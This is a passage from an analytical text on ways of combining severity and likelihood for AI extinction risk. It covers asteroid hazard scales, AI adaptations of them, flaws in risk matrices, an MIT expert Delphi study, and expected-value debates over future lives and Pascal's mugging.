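- Would the person object to a figure three times higher or lower, and on what grounds?
- What could happen in the next few years that would change the figure, and by how much?

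## Combining severity and likelihood on one scale or chart

Boards and ministers often ask for one rating of a danger instead of a severity level and a separate probability. Astronomers have rated asteroids this way since 1999, and several researchers have tried to do the same for AI. But nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause human extinction the way astronomers measure the chance of an impact, and most of the AI scales give the same top score to disasters of very different sizes.

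### The Torino scale for asteroids

The Torino scale rates the threat from an asteroid or comet as a whole number from 0 to 10. The planetary scientist Richard Binzel presented a first version at a United Nations conference in 1995, and a 1999 conference in Turin adopted a revised one. The rating depends on the probability that the object will hit the earth on a given date within the next century and the energy of the impact in megatons of TNT. The table condenses the official wording in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*.

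| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much harm |
| 1 | Green | A routine discovery that poses no unusual danger |
| 2 to 4 | Yellow | Astronomers should pay attention |
| 5 to 7 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global disaster |
| 8 to 10 | Red | A certain collision, with local, regional or global effects |

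The red levels require a probability of at least 99%. At the levels below them, a larger impact can make up for a smaller probability. An object that would release 100 megatons rises above level 0 once its chance of hitting reaches 1 in 10,000, but one that would release 100,000 megatons needs only a 1 in a million chance. The impact that killed the dinosaurs released about 100 million megatons. An asteroid of that size could score 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 or 10, depending only on how likely it was to hit.

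Asteroid 2024 YR4 had one of the highest ratings so far. A telescope in Chile first observed it on 27 December 2024, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *2024 YR4*. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the chance of a collision in December 2032 rose from 2.3% to 3.1% on 18 February 2025. It fell to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28% and finally to 0.004%, and the asteroid dropped from level 3 to level 0. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives a separately calculated peak of 2.8%, only about a tenth lower than NASA's.

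ESA describes this rise and sudden fall as a familiar pattern. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere within a strip 100 times as wide as the Earth, with every position in it equally likely. If the Earth is inside the strip, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations narrow the strip to 30 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls to zero.

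Astronomers can also improve their estimate of the other input, impact energy. It depends on the asteroid's mass and speed, and they can calculate the speed from the orbit. NASA knew only that 2024 YR4 was between 130 and 300 feet across. Since volume rises with the cube of the width, its mass was uncertain by a factor of about 12. NASA planned to use the James Webb Space Telescope to narrow the size range.

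In Smithsonian Magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat*, Binzel points out that an asteroid will either hit or miss, so any probability in between reflects our uncertainty. The same is true of p(doom). But astronomers know which observations will resolve that uncertainty, and they can often make them within weeks. No similar observation would let a rater determine whether the chance of AI extinction is nearer to 10% or 0.1%.

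Combining severity and likelihood into one number loses information, even when both are measured well. In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, Binzel (2000) says that there is no "unique or perfect translation" of a problem with several dimensions into a single dimension. Binzel recommends always reporting an object's level on the scale with the date of its encounter with Earth, because the date conveys urgency. Astronomers reworded the scale in 2005 after exaggerated press coverage of level 1 objects. According to Rayl (2005), the new wording emphasises that further tracking will almost always lower a rating to 0.

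Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which compares the risk from an object with the background risk from all objects of its size or larger. A score of 0 means the two risks are equal, and a score of 2 means the object's risk is 100 times the background risk. An AI version would need a background rate of extinction by AI, and no such rate exists.

### Dorigo's version for AI

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo, writing for Science 2.0, proposed a Torino scale for AI after signing an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development. The scale has five bands of likelihood and three levels of severity. Low severity means effects confined to one place or field, medium means major disruption to society or the environment, and high means a threat to humanity's existence.

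| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low: 0.01% or less | 0 to 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Low: 0.01% to 1% | 0 to 4 | Between 4 and 8 | 10 |
| Medium: 1% to 10% | 0 to 4 | Between 4 and 8 | 10 |
| High: 10% to 50% | 0 to 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Very high: 50% or more | 0 to 4 | Not stated | 10 |

The high-severity column has only two scores. A 0.1% chance of extinction and a 90% chance both score 10, so a sceptic and someone who expects disaster can give the same score. A score of 9 has no minimum probability, so a one-in-a-trillion chance that everyone dies, which amounts to 0.008 deaths on average, would outrank a 40% chance of major disruption to society. Someone who gives enormous weight to future generations might accept that ranking, but Dorigo doesn't argue for it. Dorigo wants attention to go to the threats with the greatest product of likelihood and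 severity, and the scoring rule works against this.

The choice of severity level therefore largely determines the score. Dorigo applies the scale to seven threats, including fake news, job losses and disruption of the stock market. Another of the seven, the handover of critical systems to algorithms, can't score above 8. Dorigo considers it a medium-severity threat that will become less likely as testing improves. A superintelligence with its own goals, also on the list, can't score below 9 because Dorigo counts it as existential. For AI-powered weapons, Dorigo puts severity at medium to high and has likelihood rising from low to high over the three periods considered. If a rater settles on high severity, the score is 10 in all three periods and doesn't reflect the rise in likelihood.

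Dorigo admits that the likelihoods are "totally arbitrary", that the severity levels are debatable, and that nobody should use the scores to allocate resources. The original scale is used to decide which asteroids deserve expensive telescope time, and Dorigo concedes that the AI version has no such clear use. It might start an argument about the individual entries. That is a reasonable use for the table of threats, but it doesn't require an index from 0 to 10, which makes the entries look more like measurements than they are.

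### Six colours and a change of meaning

*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) uses colours instead of numbers. Each colour except purple covers a range of probabilities for human extinction in the next 100 years. Each also corresponds to a level of prevention from an earlier classification by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel.

| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Level of prevention | Example |
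|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Minor tax incentives and similar programmes | Asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcano |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10% to 100% | Rationing, population control and strict regulation | AI that people cannot control |
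| Purple | Imminent | Economy on an extreme war footing | A world war about to begin |

Most of the ranges are wide because estimates of these risks are rarely more precise than a factor of ten or a hundred. Turchin and Denkenberger add that the exact figure seldom affects what people should do, since an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting calls for nearly the same response as one with a 25% chance. This is sensible, but their own scale rates a 5% extinction risk orange and a 25% risk red, and the matching responses differ much more than this reasoning suggests.

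Turchin and Denkenberger say that raters may choose a colour without estimating a probability when the probability is unknown but other features of the risk are clear, and that people could agree to call AI red on this basis. In a second table they put the probability of a catastrophe from non-aligned AI at 1% to 10%, which would be orange if probability alone decided the colour. They support a higher rating because they think such an AI could destroy all life on earth, and even spread through the universe and prevent other civilisations from appearing.

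A reader who sees red next to AI can't tell whether it means a probability above 10%, an unusually bad outcome or a need for strict regulation. The reasoning can also become circular. Turchin and Denkenberger want the scale to help policymakers decide how much prevention a risk deserves. If experts choose red because they already think AI deserves a lot of prevention, the colour adds no evidence for that view.

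Urgency also complicates the colour ratings. A risk that calls for action within about five years may move up one colour, so a rater who considers AI red and urgent could rate it purple. Turchin and Denkenberger also say that AI would be purple if people could be sure that powerful AI will arrive within 100 years and will probably turn out badly. That condition hardly fits their definition of purple as an immediate danger.

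The next table applies the three scales to estimates from earlier exercises. The Torino column treats extinction as equivalent to an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. The comparison is rough because the time periods differ. Most of the estimates run to 2100, while the Torino and colour scales cover 100 years and Dorigo's main periods are 10 and 30 years.

| Estimate | Torino rules | Dorigo | Turchin and Denkenberger, by probability alone |
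|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million (public, answering in odds) | 1 | 9 | White |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 6 | 10 | Orange |
| 3% (AI experts) | 7 | 10 | Orange |
| 25% (concerned group, for existential catastrophe) | 7 | 10 | Red |

The Torino rules and the colours preserve more of the disagreement than Dorigo's index does. None of the scales helps with choosing a row.

### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

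A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each cell gives a priority. Green usually means a risk is acceptable, yellow means someone should watch it, and red means someone must reduce it. Organisations use matrices for everything from road building to terrorism. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise matrices especially when there is little or no data, which makes them tempting for rating AI risk.

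Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematics and showed that a matrix can give a higher priority to the smaller of two risks. A small matrix is enough to produce the error:

| Chance this century | Up to 1,000 deaths | 1,000 to 1 million deaths | Over 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 1% to 10% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Under 1% | Green | Green | Yellow |

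The colours look reasonable. Now put four invented risks into the matrix and compare each colour with the expected deaths (chance times death toll).

| Risk | Chance | Deaths | Colour | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | 11% | 2,000 | Red | 220 |
| Epidemic | 9% | 900,000 | Yellow | 81,000 |
| Earthquake | 0.9% | 900,000 | Green | 8,100 |
| Human extinction | 0.9% | 8 billion | Yellow | 72 million |

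The chemical leak has the highest priority and the fewest expected deaths. The earthquake is green although it has 37 times as many expected deaths as the leak. Extinction has the same colour as the epidemic and a lower priority than the leak, although it has about 330,000 times as many expected deaths as the leak.

Better colouring can remove some of these errors. Cox set out three conditions that a sensible matrix should meet, which Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises:

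- Every red risk is larger than every green risk.
- A small change in likelihood or severity never moves a risk straight from green to red.
- Risks of equal size have the same colour, as far as possible.

The matrix above breaks the first condition because it rates the leak red and the earthquake green, though the leak is the smaller risk. Making the leak's cell yellow would solve that problem. But the first condition also rules out red anywhere in the lowest band of likelihood, so extinction could not be rated red if its likelihood fell in that band.

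To see why, suppose a designer colours the bottom right cell red because it contains human extinction. The lowest likelihood band goes down to zero, so the cell also contains a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 2 million people, or 0.002 expected deaths. The green cell at the bottom left contains a 0.9% chance of killing 900 people, or about 8 expected deaths, so a red risk would be smaller than a green one. The designer can either give extinction a lower colour than its expected deaths warrant or give a negligible risk the highest priority. Dorigo's index does the second. Splitting the lowest band into several narrower ones reduces the problem, but one of them will still go down to zero.

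Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. This can happen when the more severe risks are less likely, a pattern Eight to Late (2009) describes as common. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and a simple matrix calls each of them high above 0.5 and low below it. A risk with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 is high on one and low on the other, so it gets a medium priority. A risk with 0.375 on both is low on both, so it gets a low priority. But multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.035 for the first risk and about 0.14 for the second. In this example, every medium-priority risk is smaller than every low-priority one, so tossing a coin would work better than using the matrix.

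These mistakes occur in practice. A review of oil industry papers found that most had assigned colours inconsistently, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. The Torino scale, also a kind of matrix, has similar errors. A 0.9% chance of a 50,000-megaton impact scores 2, while a 2% chance of a 2-megaton impact scores 3, even though the expected energy is 450 megatons in the first case and 0.04 in the second. Astronomers can tolerate this because new observations soon replace most ratings, but a rating of AI extinction could stay on a company's chart for years.

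The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to keep a workshop on track and get people talking, and thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Cox's results don't count against that use, but they do count against using a matrix's colours to decide budgets. Doing so is most dangerous for a risk like extinction, which combines the highest severity with a likelihood that many people put in the lowest band.

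### The MIT Delphi study

MIT's FutureTech research group made a far more careful attempt to put AI risks on a common scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

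Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, the expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely each level was by September 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy, and MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied. These are the definitions for physical harm and financial loss:

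| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

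The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, they put five risks above 10%, but still gave every risk at least a 5% chance. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by the risk closest to loss of control, listed in the study as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.

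| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 9% |

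Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were the other two risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. It therefore overlaps with several other risks in the table.

### What the top level conceals

The 17% in the last row is the experts' estimate for the study's top severity level, which, like the British register's, has no upper limit, so it can't be read as the chance of human extinction by 2030. Suppose one AI risk has a 5% chance of killing just over a million people and another has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion. If the remaining 95% is the same for both, they get identical scores, even though the expected deaths from that 5% are about 50,000 for the first and 400 million for the second, or about 8,000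 times as many.

Harm can reach level 5 without any deaths, through a financial loss of $100 billion or a global loss of privacy. Since the level starts at either one million deaths or $100 billion, one death is in effect equated with $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may not be equivalent, and suggest, for example, that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

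The low threshold may explain much of the apparent conflict with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Saeri and colleagues note that the tournament's forecasters gave only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI disaster with more than 800 million deaths by 2030. If the chance of a disaster is inversely proportional to its death toll, as is roughly true of terrorist attacks, a 17% chance of a million deaths implies a 0.02% chance of 800 million, which is within that range. This check is rough, because some of the experts' 17% must be for harms other than deaths, but it shows that both sets of estimates could be right.

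MIT FutureTech's chart *Severity × Likelihood* plots each risk's average severity level against the chance of harm at level 3 or above. Averaging the levels is misleading here, as it is on the British scale for deaths. A risk that is certain to kill 50 people and a risk that is equally likely to do nothing or kill everyone both have an average severity of 3. The chart makes the first look worse, because it has a 100% chance of reaching level 3 and the second has only a 50% chance.

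This matters for loss of control, because people who worry about superintelligence often expect an all-or-nothing result. One expert on the panel explained that their answers were less extreme because they expected many narrow AI systems to cause moderate damage, whereas a single superintelligence would be either aligned or catastrophic. The effect may also appear in the main ranking, where false information is among the five most severe risks with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, but AI pursuing its own goals is not, even though its chance is about 17%.

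### The study's caveats and its uses

Saeri and colleagues state that their percentages are averages of what experts believe, not tested frequencies. They chose 10% as a convenient reference level, and small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. The panel disagreed most about how many points to assign to the catastrophic level, the part of the scale that matters for extinction. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, is much narrower than the real uncertainty because it reflects only how precisely the sample estimates the average opinion.

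The choice of experts may also have raised the figures. They were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters. Some had volunteered, and all rated the subjects they worked on, where their concern may be greatest. "Pragmatic mitigations" was defined so briefly that different people may have imagined different policies. The study also did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost.

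The 18 risks also should not be combined as if they were independent, because one event could belong to several categories. For example, a race between companies might lead to the release of a dangerous model that someone then uses as a weapon. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate a combined probability. Their figures imply only that it is at least 21.5%, the highest chance for any single risk.

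They are less cautious when they say that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Two of the frameworks they cite are American guidelines for dams, and engineers can inspect a dam and study past failures. Applying such a limit to AI treats a panel's average belief as an engineering estimate. The comparison does show that a government that believed the panel would have strong grounds to act.

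The study is still useful for its original purpose of sorting AI risks into rough priorities. A regulator with a small staff can see that experts put weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities near the top, though it should ignore differences as small as 3.49 against 3.47. Weapons and cyberattacks also came first when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, with 26.8% choosing them. The comparison between scenarios is useful too, because the panel thought that affordable measures would roughly halve the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals, and that might be about right even if both percentages are too high.

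### A chart that keeps the death tolls separate

Engineers use a chart that avoids an open-ended top level. It plots the number of deaths along the bottom and the probability of at least that many deaths up the side, and each step on either axis is a tenfold increase. A risk appears as a falling line instead of a single point or cell, and the chance of extinction is the height of the line at eight billion deaths.

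The 2022 tournament's medians for AI give two points on such a line for each group. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the experts' median is 12%, nearly six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. The experts' median for extinction is a quarter of their median for that disaster, and the superforecasters' is 18% of theirs. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about whether AI would cause an enormous disaster than about whether anyone would survive one.

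## Combining severity and likelihood by multiplication

Multiplying likelihood by death toll gives expected deaths, a single figure that avoids the open-ended top level of a severity scale. About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If AI has a 0.1% chance of killing them all this century, the expected deaths are 0.001 × 8.3 billion, or 8.3 million. If the chance is 25%, the figure is about 2.1 billion.

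Those probabilities are roughly what the sceptics and the concerned group in the *Roots of Disagreement* study gave for existential catastrophe. They differ by a factor of 250, and so do the products. Each product is an average over possible outcomes, not a forecast of the death toll. If the sceptics are right, the death toll will almost certainly be zero, and the figure of 8.3 million reflects a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies.

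A government choosing between policies needs to know how much each one would reduce expected deaths. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To prevent as many expected deaths among people now alive, a $1 billion AI safety programme would have to lower the chance of extinction by 200,000 divided by 8.3 billion, or 0.0024 percentage points. That is about a fortieth of the risk for someone who puts it at 0.1%, and a ten-thousandth for someone who puts it at 25%. Either could support the programme without counting future generations if they expected it to reduce the risk by that much.

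### Adding future people

Anyone who agrees with Parfit that the worst part of extinction is the loss of everything that could have followed will want to count future people too. Bostrom did so in a 2013 paper. Suppose a billion people live on earth at any one time for the next billion years. That makes $10^{18}$ years of life, or $10^{16}$ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom considered this conservative, because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, is then worth

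$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}$$

lives in expectation, which is 100 million people.

Severity is now so large that the product is huge even when the likelihood is small. A 0.1% chance of extinction gives an expected loss of $10^{13}$ lives, more than a thousand times the present population. A 25% chance makes the expected loss 250 times as large, but the lower figure is already enough to rank extinction above almost any other problem. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance gives an expected loss of 10,000 lives.

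The severity figure is also far more uncertain than the likelihood. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated $10^{14}$ future lives if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, and $10^{36}$ if it fills the Milky Way. The second number is $10^{22}$ times the first, whereas the disputed likelihood estimates differ by a factor of 250.

### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that extra happy lives make the world better and that expected value is the right guide, but objects to how Bostrom and others calculate it.

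Bostrom's cut of $10^{-8}$ applies to the total risk over a billion years. To have a $10^{-8}$ chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries. Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a moral priority, often put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. This seemingly tiny cut therefore requires a risk about 100,000 times lower, in this century and every later one. People today can do something about the risk in their own century, but probably very little about the risk in the year 500,000.

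Thorstad's next correction concerns background risk. If people survive AI, something else could still kill everyone later, so preventing one catastrophe doesn't secure the whole billion years. Suppose the risk of extinction is $r$ in every century. The number of centuries that humanity can expect to complete is

$$(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{1-r}{r},$$

which is 4 if the risk is 20% and 99 if it is 1%. The table shows how Thorstad's calculation changes four estimates of future lives.

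| Future | No background risk | 1% per century | 20% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billion people on earth for a billion years | $10^{16}$ | $10^{11}$ | $4 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Ten billion people on earth for a million years | $10^{14}$ | $10^{12}$ | $4 \times 10^{10}$ |
| People settle the solar system | $10^{27}$ | $10^{21}$ | $4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| People settle the Milky Way | $10^{36}$ | $10^{27}$ | $4 \times 10^{25}$ |

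Suppose somebody lowers this century's risk by $10^{-8}$ and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. In Bostrom's scenario, surviving this century is worth the century's own billion lives plus all those expected afterwards. At a 20% risk per century, that total is 5 billion lives, so the reduction is worth $10^{-8}$ × 5 billion, or 50 lives. At a 1% risk, it is worth 1,000 lives. Bostrom's figure was 100 million. If only people alive today count, the same reduction is worth 83 lives.

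If $v$ people live in each century and the background risk is $r$ per century, a cut of size $f$ in this century's risk is worth $fv/r$ lives. A cut of a given size is therefore worth less when the background risk is higher, and Thorstad points out that people who stress how high the risk is may be helping their opponents. If a programme instead removes a tenth of this century's risk, $f$ is $0.1r$ and the $r$ cancels, so in Bostrom's scenario the programme is worth 100 million lives whether the risk is 20% or 1%.

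The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after the current century, humanity could expect to last about a million more centuries. The cut of $10^{-8}$ would then save about 10 million lives in expectation, a tenth of Bostrom's figure. Thorstad doubts that later generations would cooperate to keep the risk that low, partly because no generation can punish its descendants for carelessness. If this generation runs a 10% risk, the next 100,000 generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

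Those are good reasons to think a permanently safe future is unlikely, but an unlikely future can still account for most of the expected value. Suppose a rater gives it a 1% chance and otherwise expects a 20% risk in every century. The cut is then worth 0.01 × 10 million plus 0.99 × 50, or about 100,000 lives, nearly all of them from the safe future. The value falls back to around 50 only if the rater is almost certain that no such future will happen.

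Thorstad's final correction concerns population. The largest estimates of future lives depend on how many people a planet or galaxy could hold, whereas demographers ask how many children people will choose to have. The average number of births per woman has fallen from over 5 in 1965 to about 2.3. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a disaster. Cutting the risk by $10^{-8}$ would then save at most 300 future lives.

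Thorstad disputes predictions that groups with large families, or technology that makes raising children easier, will reverse the decline. He argues that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. These arguments are convincing for the next century or two. But projecting every future birth means assuming that people will keep making similar choices for thousands of years, which nobody has good grounds to predict. Such a projection also leaves out digital minds, which, as Thorstad notes, could be designed to multiply.

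Thorstad uses a published estimate for biological threats to show how much the corrections matter. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of extinction from such threats by 1% of its current level. On their most favourable model, each year of life saved would cost between 12.5 cents and $5. If the programme affects only this century and the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. But if the total risk is 1% per century, the programme saves a year of life for $13 to $50, which is still less than the charities spend.

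### Tiny chances of vast rewards

A rater might accept a calculation dominated by a 1% chance of a safe future, but the same arithmetic can let far smaller chances dominate too. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells it as a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon.

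The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected reward is therefore 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet. Being more sceptical wouldn't have saved him, because the mugger could have promised more. Yudkowsky points out in his post that the size of a promise can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

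Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the mugger's magic with Bostrom's estimate of future lives. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger says the brewery also makes the only vaccine and needs the price of one more pint to pay its electricity bill. The descendant gives the story one chance in a quadrillion. Multiplying that by $10^{16}$ lives gives ten expected lives for a £2 pint. The descendant objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early for some other reason, but that still leaves a tenth of a life. A background extinction risk of 20% per century would be a better defence, since the pint would then buy only a little over four hours of one person's life.

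Balfour's mugger then argues that every ordinary choice has some tiny chance of ending humanity. Driving to one shop instead of another might cause a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant replies that such possibilities cancel out, and the mugger answers that they are unlikely to cancel exactly. The mugger may be right, but the descendant still has no reason to prefer either shop without some way of telling which is safer. Work on controlling AI differs to the extent that people have evidence it helps.

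### What it costs to stop multiplying

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that any rule that lets Pascal keep his wallet, as it seems he obviously should, has strange results in other cases. In the paper's example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. The next ticket gives 100 years, with a probability about 0.1% lower again. Each swap seems worth making. But after 50,000 swaps, the person has a probability below 1 in $10^{21}$ of getting $10^{50{,}000}$ years, and dies that night.

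Beckstead and Thomas call a person reckless if they would make every swap, and timid if they would refuse one of the swaps however large the reward. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The most natural way to be timid is to cap how good an outcome can be. Suppose ten billion years of happy life comes close to the cap. One coin toss gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives $10^{80}$ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A timid person has to prefer the first toss, because the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra happy years.

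A ceiling also makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts. If people in distant galaxies have already brought the universe close to the ceiling, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty here would achieve almost nothing. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) similarly objects that the right choice between a safe option and a gamble today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

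Wilkinson defends a conclusion that most people find absurd. In one example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets and save one life for certain, or on physics research with a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice, however small the chance. The argument relies on weaker principles than always maximising expected value, such as the idea that a big enough increase in the reward can make up for a very slightly lower chance of getting it. Wilkinson also distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, which Wilkinson calls "clearly foolish".

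There is good reason to distrust intuitions about a 1% chance, but recklessness has problems that don't depend on them. The St Petersburg gamble has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless person must therefore think the gamble is better than any prize it can pay. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has similar problems, and that reckless people will also give up any finite good for the slightest chance of an infinite one.

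### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of the idea. If the threshold is one in 100,000, for example, Pascal can refuse to hand over his wallet even if value has no upper limit.

The result depends on how finely an analyst divides the possibilities. If AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, splitting that into 10,000 equally likely scenarios with different dates and causes gives each a one-in-a-million chance. The rule would then ignore every scenario, and so the whole 1% risk. Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at either end, except to break ties. But then creating $10^{80}$ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one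 life with a probability just above it.

A threshold also works badly when many people each contribute a little. If a thousand donors each lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, together they lower it by 0.1 percentage points, yet each donor applying the threshold would ignore the effect of their own donation. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares this to voting. One vote very rarely decides an election, but most people don't consider voting an example of Pascal's mugging.

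Monton also argues that maximising expected value only makes sense for gambles that people repeat often enough for luck to average out, and nobody lives long enough to do that with a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble. Wilkinson replies that many people make such choices, so the results can average out across the world. This reply works for charities whose failures are separate, but much less well for extinction, because after one loss nobody would be left to benefit from the other gambles.

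### Whether 1% or 10% is tiny

An obvious reply is that estimates of AI risk aren't tiny. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 380 times a threshold of one in 100,000, and the AI experts' 3% is 3,000 times as high. Of the main estimates of extinction risk, only the public's 1 in 30 million, given when people answered in odds, is below that threshold. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, without relying on a theory about future generations.

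This reply assumes a probability that people dispute. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that 1% or 10% has any more support than one in a million, so they won't accept an argument that starts from 1%. Lohn suggests that the superforecasters' certainty that a catastrophe will happen is probably much lower than the 0.38% they gave as its likelihood. If someone's 10% mostly means "I can't rule it out", it resembles Pascal's reason for giving the mugger any chance at all.

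One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the conclusion would still hold if the estimated probability were much lower. If someone says that a 5% risk of everyone dying justifies strict rules for AI companies, evidence about AI could weaken their claim. If they then say that one in a billion would be enough, because $10^{16}$ lives are at stake, hardly any evidence about AI could change their conclusion, and they are relying on the same arithmetic as the mugger. The size of the risk is also separate from the effect of any one action, since the chance of extinction could be 10% while the chance that a particular donation prevents it is one in a trillion.

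### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In some cases, the expected loss has no finite value at all. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind in 2009, in a paper on catastrophic climate change, and called it the dismal theorem. The argument has four steps:

1. A loss hurts people more the poorer they already are. In the formula Weitzman used, which is common in economics, the value of one more unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero.
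2. Nobody knows exactly how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, and limited data can't settle how wide the range of possible answers is.
3. When analysts average over that uncertainty, they get a distribution with a "fat tail", in which extreme warming becomes less likely only slowly as it gets more extreme.
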